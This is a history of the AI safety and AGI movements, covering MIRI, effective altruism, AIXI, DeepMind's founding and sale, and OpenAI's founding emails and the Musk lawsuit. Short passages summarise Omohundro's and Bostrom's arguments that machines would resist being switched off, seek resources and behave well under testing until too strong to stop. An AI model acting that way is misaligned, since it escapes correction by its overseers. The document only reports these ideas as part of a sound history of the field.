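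Paying people to do this work also required wealthy donors and a place to meet them. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. It held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference, at Stanford in May 2006, and then held one every year until 2012 in California or New York. The Summits gave a nonprofit with hardly any academic standing access to scientists, founders and investors. Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit, the same year he co-founded DeepMind.

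Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the institute's first big donor, supported it before the Summits began. He matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–2006 and joined the advisory board that February, three months before the Stanford event. The Summits probably helped keep him as a donor and attract others. Five years after Thiel's match, Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans ran a similar scheme worth up to $125,000.

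These amounts could pay for only a few salaries. In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, which was more than the maximum Thiel had offered to match. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Under him the institute adopted ordinary bookkeeping and donor records, sold the Summit to Singularity University and held its first workshop on logic and probability. The institute became MIRI in January 2013.

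### Effective altruism joins

Effective altruists and people worried about AI were already neighbours in Oxford. Toby Ord was one of Bostrom's early researchers. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, and they talked about the duty to give. Together they founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2013 the charity evaluator GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco, across the bay from MIRI in Berkeley.

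They also reasoned similarly. Effective altruists ask how much good one more person or dollar would do, which depends on the scale of a problem and how neglected it is. Human extinction outranks almost every other problem in scale because it would end every present life and prevent all future ones. Neglect matters because, if each doubling of the number of people working on a problem brings the same amount of progress, the gain from adding one person to a field of *n* people is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Someone joining a field of ten then adds about a thousand times as much as someone joining a field of ten thousand. Since so few people worked on AI risk, even someone who thought a catastrophe unlikely could conclude that working to prevent it was the best use of a career.

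The probability of a catastrophe and the chance that research could reduce it were both very uncertain inputs to this calculation, and people relied mainly on arguments like Yudkowsky's to estimate them. A problem may also be neglected because competent people looked at it and found little they could do.

Some effective altruists saw these weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, questioned the institute's staff in February 2011 and then corresponded with Tallinn about it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in the first phone call. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, in which he doubted whether such speculative work could produce useful or measurable results. He later changed his mind about the field's importance, and Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016.

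The two movements drew closer from 2013, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Career advice then brought in people who had never read a transhumanist mailing list. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of the Oxford group in 2011, advised students and graduates on how to do the most good with their careers, and reducing risks from AI became one of its main recommendations. The safety researcher Richard Ngo dates the serious push to about 2014 or 2015.

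Friendship seems to have drawn people in as much as argument did. One participant in an online discussion with Ngo counted about a dozen people who had attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full-time in AI safety. That was far more than from other colleges at the same university, and the participant attributed it to "social contagion". This is only an anecdote, but if people had joined purely because of the arguments, there would be no reason for so many to come from one college.

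### Ngo's eleven founders

In the same discussion, Ngo divided the field's members into four waves. The "founders" created its early institutions and ideas before about 2015. The "old guard" joined or supported them in the same period, including Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who both later worked at OpenAI. The "safety scalers", including Ngo, arrived between about 2015 and 2020, as the field became more professional, and the "newcomers" came later.

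Ngo gave a full list of members only for the first wave. Four of its eleven founders worked for the Singularity Institute: Yudkowsky, its later president Michael Vassar, and the researchers Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. The others were Bostrom, Hanson, Karnofsky, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who became the rationalists' most widely read blogger, Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer from the early mailing lists, and Geoff Anders, who founded a research group called Leverage. Ngo warned that he based his lists on vague impressions from gossip and other unreliable sources.

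The list is useful testimony because Ngo knows many of these people and had no need to make the group look small. But it also reflects his tastes. In the same discussion, he argued that a few exceptional people produce most progress, and he wondered whether his networks led him to overrate people connected with Leverage.

His definition covers anyone who set up early institutions, but he leaves out several such people. Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel co-founded the Singularity Institute, Emerson launched its Summits and Muehlhauser reorganised it. At Oxford, Sandberg and Ord worked with Bostrom almost from the start. He also leaves out the donors, although neither institute could have paid its staff without Martin, Thiel or Tallinn. If founding a field includes supplying its ideas, Good and Vinge could also count as founders, as could Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued in 2008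 that machines with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

Adding all of them roughly doubles the list. A generous count of everyone who wrote, organised or gave money might reach several dozen, which is still tiny for a new research field. The evidence that the group was small is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had eleven members or that these particular people were indispensable.

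### Why did students do it?

Dai asked Ngo why starting a field had been left to "a bunch of kids/students" when Vinge had described the danger in 1993. Bostrom was working on his doctorate when he became interested, and Yudkowsky was about twenty when he co-founded the institute. Nobody with an established reputation had started a field, and Dai took this as a sign that starting one requires a very rare combination of circumstances.

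Ngo was not surprised, because he thought young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields. In his view, older researchers have expertise and resources, but they also think within existing frameworks and have much more to lose, which outweighs those advantages.

Dai replied that cryptography, game theory, decision theory and the theory of computation were counterexamples, because their founders were much more established. John von Neumann was already a famous mathematician when he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944, and Claude Shannon worked at Bell Labs when he developed a mathematical theory of cryptography. Dai acknowledged that, unlike AI safety, these fields were narrow and mathematical at the start.

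That difference may explain more than age does. Von Neumann could prove a theorem about games, and other mathematicians could check it whatever they thought of the subject. Someone who warned about superintelligence in 1995 had nothing comparable to offer a journal or a hiring committee, so a professor would have risked their reputation for little gain. Dai's examples are also less one-sided than they look, since Alan Turing was in his early twenties when he worked out the theory of computation, and Ralph Merkle was a student when he helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages.

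Established researchers, including Good and Donald Michie, had tried to organise. But Michie had to find sympathisers by writing letters one at a time, while in 1996 a teenager with an internet connection could reach most of the interested people in the world through one mailing list. Ngo suggested that the early years of blogging were a unique period that nobody can now repeat.

Another obstacle may have been that people who worried about AI left the problem to others. Dai read one of Vinge's novels as a first-year student in 1994 and began to worry that AI might take over, but he assumed that plenty of cleverer people would work on the problem and went into cryptography.

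## Who revived the goal of building AGI, and how did DeepMind begin?

Others in this circle wanted to build AGI themselves. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had left university teaching, founded the company Webmind in New York in the late 1990s. Its staff wrote commercial software for tasks such as predicting financial markets while trying to build a general intelligence out of many small programs that exchanged information. Shane Legg worked there. Webmind ran out of money in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

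Eliezer Yudkowsky visited the company in 2000. Goertzel writes in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky came to persuade the team to stop, or at least to think very hard about how to make AGI good for everyone. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was designing to build AGI himself.

Goertzel wrote this in 2025, in a reply to Yudkowsky's latest book, so he had a reason to stress the contradiction. He may also date the plea for caution too early, because Yudkowsky's writings from 2000 call for superintelligence as soon as possible. The story about Flare fits 2000 better. Either way, the people trying to build AGI and the people worried about it already knew each other, and Goertzel later included a chapter by Yudkowsky in his book on AGI.

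### A name for the goal

Legg suggested the title of that book, but the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation. He warned that such systems, together with nanotechnology, would upset the military balance and start an arms race.

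Gubrud did not know Goertzel or Legg, but he had some connection to their world. He wrote the paper for a Foresight Institute conference, and three years later Yudkowsky and his co-founders planned the Singularity Institute at a Foresight gathering.

Goertzel's recollections contain two wrong dates. He dates the book to 2005, but Springer published the hardcover on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007. He also recalls meeting Gubrud at the second AGI conference, in 2010. The second conference was in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2009, and the 2010 conference was the third, in Switzerland. The meeting is more likely to have been in 2009, because Gubrud lived in Maryland and Goertzel describes the two of them as neighbours who had never met.

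Peter Voss wrote a chapter of the book and was running his own AGI company, so he may well have joined the discussion about the name. He remembers a joint decision, but the credit to Legg is better supported because Legg has also said in an interview that he proposed the phrase to Goertzel.

Goertzel did not much like the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but he preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" implied that existing systems were "weak AI", which seemed an insult to the people who had built them. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, which psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

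### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

Legg had written his master's thesis on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. After Webmind, he did a doctorate under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano. In 2000 Hutter had introduced AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent.

On each turn, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible without knowing what kind of environment it is in. AIXI chooses each action as follows.

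1. It considers every computer program that could be producing the environment, and discards those that conflict with what it has observed so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−*l*), where *l* is the program's length in bits. A program that is one bit longer counts half as much. This is Solomonoff's version of the rule that simple explanations deserve more trust.
3. For every possible plan, including plans that depend on later observations, it works out the total reward under each program, multiplies it by the program's weight and adds up the results.
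4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

Legg and Hutter then used the same ideas to score any agent. They summed up their definition, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2007, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

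Suppose there were only two environments, a button game with K = 3 and a maze with K = 5. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.)

| | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Υ | | 0.119 | 0.094 |

Agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and agent B scores 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.094. A scores higher because the measure gives the simpler environment four times as much weight. If both environments counted equally, B would score higher, since its rewards add up to 1.5 and A's to 1.1. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much, so most of the complicated tasks that people associate with intelligence hardly affect the score.

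Nobody can compute the measure, partly because there are infinitely many environments, but more fundamentally because no program can work out K for every environment. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. A programmer could add a few instructions that make it search for an environment with K above a million and then run that environment. The new program would describe the environment in little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the finding that its shortest description takes over a million. Researchers can find short descriptions, but in general they cannot prove that there is no shorter one. Nobody can run AIXI either, because it relies on the same kind of sum over all programs.

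In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness, an Australian computer scientist, approximated the scores of several simple agents by testing them on randomly generated programs. But the scores also depend on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Hutter and his student Jan Leike, who later led safety research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, showed in 2015 that AIXI can behave poorly forever if the language is badly chosen.

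This was the most formal work to come out of the group, and mathematicians could check it regardless of their views on the future of AI. It made "general intelligence" precise enough to argue about, but it gave no practical method for building anything. It also contains nothing about whether the agent's goals are good for people. In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg warned that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power.

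### The lunatic fringe meets

Legg chose not to use "AGI" in that thesis, which he finished in 2008. He later told *MIT Technology Review* that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put people on the "lunatic fringe". He seems to have been avoiding the label more than the subject, since he titled the thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". It won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

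Goertzel instead organised meetings under the new name. The first was a workshop in Bethesda, near Washington, on 20 and 21 May 2006, a week after the first Singularity Summit. KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006) lists speakers from universities and IBM. The proceedings, listed in dblp's *AGI 2006*, include a collection of definitions of intelligence by Legg and Hutter.

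Goertzel (2007) described the workshop as probably the first big encounter between academic AI researchers and "radical futurists" such as Yudkowsky. He noticed that the two groups differed little, and he thought many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit to their colleagues. That may be true, but academics who accepted an invitation to such a workshop were not a typical sample of AI researchers.

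He also guessed that at a mainstream AI conference of 2,000 people, at least 50 would now want to talk about human-level intelligence. He regarded this as progress, because five years earlier such conferences had held no sessions on the subject.

In *ANNOUNCEMENT* (2007), Goertzel called the 2006 workshop small and invited members of Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list to the first full conference, AGI-08, which was held in Memphis in March 2008. The organisers expected 100 AI researchers to attend, mostly scientists with doctorates, according to a press release, *Taking AI to next level* (2008). The programme contained 49 papers.

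The conference grew slowly. The first call for papers for the following year's meeting, *Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2008), limited attendance to 150. The organisers received 67 submissions and accepted 46 as full or position papers, according to Goertzel in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. Attendance did not exceed 200 until 2011, when the conference met at Google's headquarters. The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes Goertzel as saying that the 2011 meeting had less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than before.

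Goertzel's circle gave the goal of building AGI a name and a regular meeting place, but the goal also survived outside that circle. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng recalls helping to organise a workshop on human-level AI in the mid-2000s at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. He too remembers that AGI was controversial then, and that only a very small group of deep-learning researchers worked towards it.

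### DeepMind's first investor

In 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, which Geoffrey Hinton had founded at University College London. There he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had designed video games and run a games studio before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Hassabis also wanted to build general intelligence. He argued that they could hire far more people with investors' money than with university grants. DeepMind's third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked for charities and on public policy.

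Much of the detail about what followed comes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He also interviewed others, but his account probably leans towards Hassabis's view of events.

Legg knew where to find people with money and an interest in AGI. In August 2010 he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Hassabis hesitated on stage before saying that he wanted to build "AGI". He proposed a middle way between copying the brain cell by cell and ignoring it, in which researchers would find out what methods the brain uses to learn and remember, then write their own programs that use those methods.

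According to Mallaby's account, retold in a *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, who was hosting a party at his house. Hassabis had learned that Thiel played chess, so before pitching the company, he talked about how bishops and knights make the game interesting because they are worth about the same but move so differently. Thiel invited them back to explain their plans. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Thiel invested £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million.

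So Yudkowsky, the man best known for warning against AGI, introduced DeepMind to Thiel, its first major investor. Thiel was also the first big donor to Yudkowsky's institute. It is unclear how much the introduction mattered, because Legg and Hassabis were already planning the company and might have reached Thiel another way or found other money.

Thiel liked the investment partly because hardly anyone else would have made it. By late 2012 he refused to put in more, saying the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Building AGI was still an eccentric aim, but the techniques DeepMind used had become fashionable. That autumn a neural network from Hinton's group won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in December Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against each other for Hinton's tiny company. A *Book review* of Mallaby on LessWrong nonetheless calls Thiel's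 claim that DeepMind was too mainstream bizarre for 2012.

Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk both put money into DeepMind's effort to build AGI partly because they were worried about AGI. Tallinn, another of the Singularity Institute's donors, was also an early investor. He has said that he invests in AI companies partly to have a voice on safety. Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's investment firm in 2012. According to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, mainly to watch what it was doing.

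### What Legg said about the danger

In June 2011, less than a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg answered a LessWrong member's questions about the risks of AI. The interview's introduction described his theoretical work with Hutter but did not mention DeepMind.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. When the interviewer asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said the answer depended on definitions. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", but did not think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering unlikely, because a machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

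He was less sure than I. J. Good about an intelligence explosion. He expected the people who understood the first human-level AI to make it significantly more capable before it started to improve itself. After that, progress "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible programs might gain less and less from extra computing power.

When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building it, Legg said he saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He argued that nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". This is a serious argument for learning about such systems by building parts of them, though it also suited Legg, who had just started a company to build them. One reader objected that researchers could gain a concrete understanding of AGI without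 trying to build one, by studying a range of designs and checking that they are safe before going further.

Legg also thought that more money would do little by itself, because the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the study of AGI risk to remain on the fringe until people believed that AGI might come within their lifetimes. But he feared that once they did, large companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

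### What came from the universities

DeepMind's first well-known program used almost no technical ideas from the mailing lists. In 2013 its researchers reported that one program had learned to play seven Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen, the score and the available moves. It outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

A neural network looked at the screen and estimated, for each possible move *a*, a value *Q*, the total future score that the move would lead to. After each move, the program compared its estimate with a target,

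target = *r* + γ × max *Q*(next screen, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *a*′ stands for the moves available next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. The program then adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to the target. At first the estimates are nearly random, but every reward corrects the value of the move just before it. That correction then spreads backwards to earlier moves.

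Christopher Watkins described this method, Q-learning, in his 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed since around 1980. The Atari paper also used a type of neural network that Yann LeCun and others had developed in the 1980s. Volodymyr Mnih, the paper's lead author, had studied with Hinton in Toronto, and his co-author David Silver had earned his doctorate in Alberta, where Sutton taught.

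The company took a research style and at least one useful analogy from neuroscience. The program stored its past moves and learned from random samples of them. The researchers later compared this to how the hippocampus, a brain region that Hassabis had studied, replays recent experience. But Long-Ji Lin had already used the technique in reinforcement learning in 1992, so the researchers may have drawn encouragement from neuroscience more than the idea itself.

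The two worlds overlapped. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated, Legg told Despres that he was interested in reinforcement-learning algorithms, neural networks and the safety of advanced AI at the same time. Veness had worked with Hutter and Silver on an approximation of AIXI, helped researchers in Alberta turn Atari games into a standard test, and later joined DeepMind. Testing one program on many games, instead of perfecting a program for each, also resembles Legg and Hutter's idea of adding up rewards over many environments.

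Even the aim of building AGI did not come from the circle alone. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", though Hassabis shared the belief that a single project had the best chance of making AI safe. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. Legg brought the circle's ideas and contacts to DeepMind, while Hassabis had come to much the same ambition through games and neuroscience.

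### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind needed more money than its investors would give, and Hassabis disliked spending time asking for it. Musk had boasted to Google co-founder Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind, which may have helped interest Google in buying the company.

Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg. He thought Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, to keep Google from owning it. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Google announced the purchase in January 2014, and the *Financial Times* put the price at £400 million.

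The founders obtained several conditions from Google. According to a *Book Review* on the site AI Book Review, DeepMind kept some independence and its headquarters stayed in London. Google also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics and safety board. In 2019, journalists reported a further agreement that such a board would control any AGI DeepMind built. Suleyman, who did not come from the transhumanist circle, pushed hardest for the board.

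Outsiders could not tell whether these promises had any force, because Google did not publish the agreement or name the board's members. After the sale, LessWrong's interviewer asked Legg for a follow-up and included a question about the board, but Legg replied that the company was not speaking to the media. In 2015, the board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Before the end of the year, both were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI.

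## What part did fear of AI play in founding OpenAI and Anthropic?

In January 2014, Elon Musk failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Less than two years later, he and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, launched OpenAI to build AGI. Both had already publicly called superintelligence a threat to humanity's survival.

### *Superintelligence* and two of its readers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that the first machine to far surpass human intelligence could determine humanity's future. An intelligence explosion might take it from about human ability to far beyond it within days or months. The project that owns the machine could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overrule everyone else. Bostrom agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and with Steve Omohundro that most goals would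 lead a machine to seek resources and resist being switched off. Tests might not expose a dangerous machine, because it would have reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. People would therefore have to work out how to control a superintelligent machine before building one.

The argument depends heavily on how fast the change happens. If several laboratories advanced at a similar pace over many years, perhaps none would gain such an advantage, and people could correct mistakes along the way. Bostrom took most of the argument's steps from earlier writers, but he put them in order, and a university press published them.

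Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, he described how a spam filter built for "recursive self-improvement" could get rid of spam by getting rid of people, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014). At MIT the same month, he suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Leaf (2017) recalls in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*.

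Musk's worry began before Bostrom's book, however. In Readly's *The control key* (2023), Demis Hassabis, who was already running an AGI company in 2012, remembers visiting Musk's rocket factory that year. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. If Hassabis remembers this correctly, Musk heard the warning two years before the book came out.

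Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post in March, he asked for government regulation and thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI. So Altman was already discussing superintelligence with people close to the safety community before he proposed a laboratory.

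### The reasons in the emails

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could stop developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if the project worked. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

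Altman's conclusion also depends on the new laboratory being more careful than Google and on its existence not causing both to rush. He did not argue for either point in that email.

By June Altman had a plan to create "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed that when it was unclear what use of the technology would be good for the world, five people would decide. They were himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune was already funding Open Philanthropy. Musk replied, "Agree on all." In October Altman proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026). In November Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

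These messages are better evidence than a mission statement, because the founders wrote them privately and at the time. But Altman was also asking Musk for money, and Musk's fear of AI was well known. Musk's 2024 complaint accuses Altman of exploiting that fear. Altman's blog posts count somewhat against this accusation, since he had published the same worry three months before he pitched the project.

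Musk testified to the jury that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The dates make this doubtful. *The New York Times* placed the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had agreed to Altman's plan, though his biographer Walter Isaacson placed it in 2013, which would fit Musk's account. A commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, suspects that Musk would have found another reason to start his own project without Page's insult.

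In the emails, Musk worried more about DeepMind than about Page. His first idea for OpenAI's name was "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, according to emails that OpenAI has published. The founders gave no evidence in these messages that Hassabis wanted to rule anyone. But a rival could easily interpret Hassabis's preference for a single AGI project as a plan for one company to control AGI.

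The fear of Google also depended on the fear of AI. Google's lead in machine learning would otherwise have been a problem mainly for its competitors. That lead could threaten everyone only if the first AGI gave its owner something like Bostrom's decisive advantage. Bostrom's argument can support a halt to AI development, but Musk and Altman thought a halt was impossible and took the argument as a reason to build AGI first.

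### Recruits, critics and ambition

The founders also had to win over researchers, above all Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google and had helped build the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Musk told the court that after he recruited Sutskever, Page never spoke to him again (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

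On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. OpenAI had offered its first researchers $175,000 a year, and it added $100,000 the day after the launch. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. The founding team therefore gave up a lot of money, although they received some Y Combinator stock. Their pay does not show whether they joined because they were concerned about AI, wanted the freedom to publish or wanted to work with their colleagues.

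Musk wrote that the "whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent, so the announcement's promise to benefit humanity was at least partly meant to recruit people.

Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out sent Musk an essay by the rationalist Scott Alexander, one of Richard Ngo's eleven founders, and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded it, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised the worry in the essay's own terms. If an intelligence explosion comes fast, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for now, partly because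 it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

The founders took the argument seriously enough to answer it, but they had already opened the lab, and the argument did not make them reconsider that decision. They had also told the public something rather different about openness.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders expected to need far more money for computers than donors would give, so they discussed forming a for-profit company. A proposed split gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Sutskever and the co-founder Greg Brockman about 11% each. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that this structure could make him the dictator. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was "truly" his primary motivation. They admitted that the prospect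 of getting rich had influenced their own decisions too. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they sent the email.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% and wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", according to Internal Tech Emails' *The Tech Emails Files*.

Ambition and fear are compatible, since someone who thinks AGI will decide everything has a strong reason to want control of it. It is harder to say which came first. Sutskever and Brockman still could not tell what drove Altman after working with him for almost two years.

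The trial did not settle the question either. Altman testified that he and the other founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026). The 2017 emails support this, but the claim also suited his defence, since Musk, the plaintiff, had wanted control. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk vowed to appeal.

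### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that he thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the tweet, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

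The claim about DeepMind has the best support. Sebastian Mallaby describes how Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, but they might have found money without that introduction.

Altman can say who got him interested in AGI, but "many of us" is too vague to check. The phrase probably doesn't describe DeepMind's founders, who seem to have become interested in AGI in other ways.

Altman said Yudkowsky was "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI, but the documents do not show this. In the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founders discuss Google, DeepMind, safety, pay and governance, and never mention him. They could have talked about him elsewhere, and he certainly had an indirect influence. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work, and the head of Yudkowsky's institute read a draft for Altman's blog. "Critical" is accurate only if it includes indirect influence. Altman's statement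 is some evidence because he took part in the decision, but he made it seven years later, about a man who was publicly attacking his company.

No founding document could establish the broadest claim, made in a tweet by Altman, that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman may not have meant it entirely seriously. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) mentions that people could read the tweet as trolling, and quotes Yudkowsky recalling that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created.

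### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. In return, Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) makes clear that the partnership mattered more than the money. The funder wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build "transformative AI", advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Safety researchers needed such places to work, and their presence would make the subject more respectable.

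Open Philanthropy also reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. This helps explain why its grant was eight times the $3.75 million that MIRI received later that year, also over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, and listed Alexander's essay among its sources.

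The page ends with unusual disclosures. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which organisations qualified. It did not specify whether Amodei and Christiano had helped to judge their own employer, but publishing the ties allowed outsiders to ask. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures from August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

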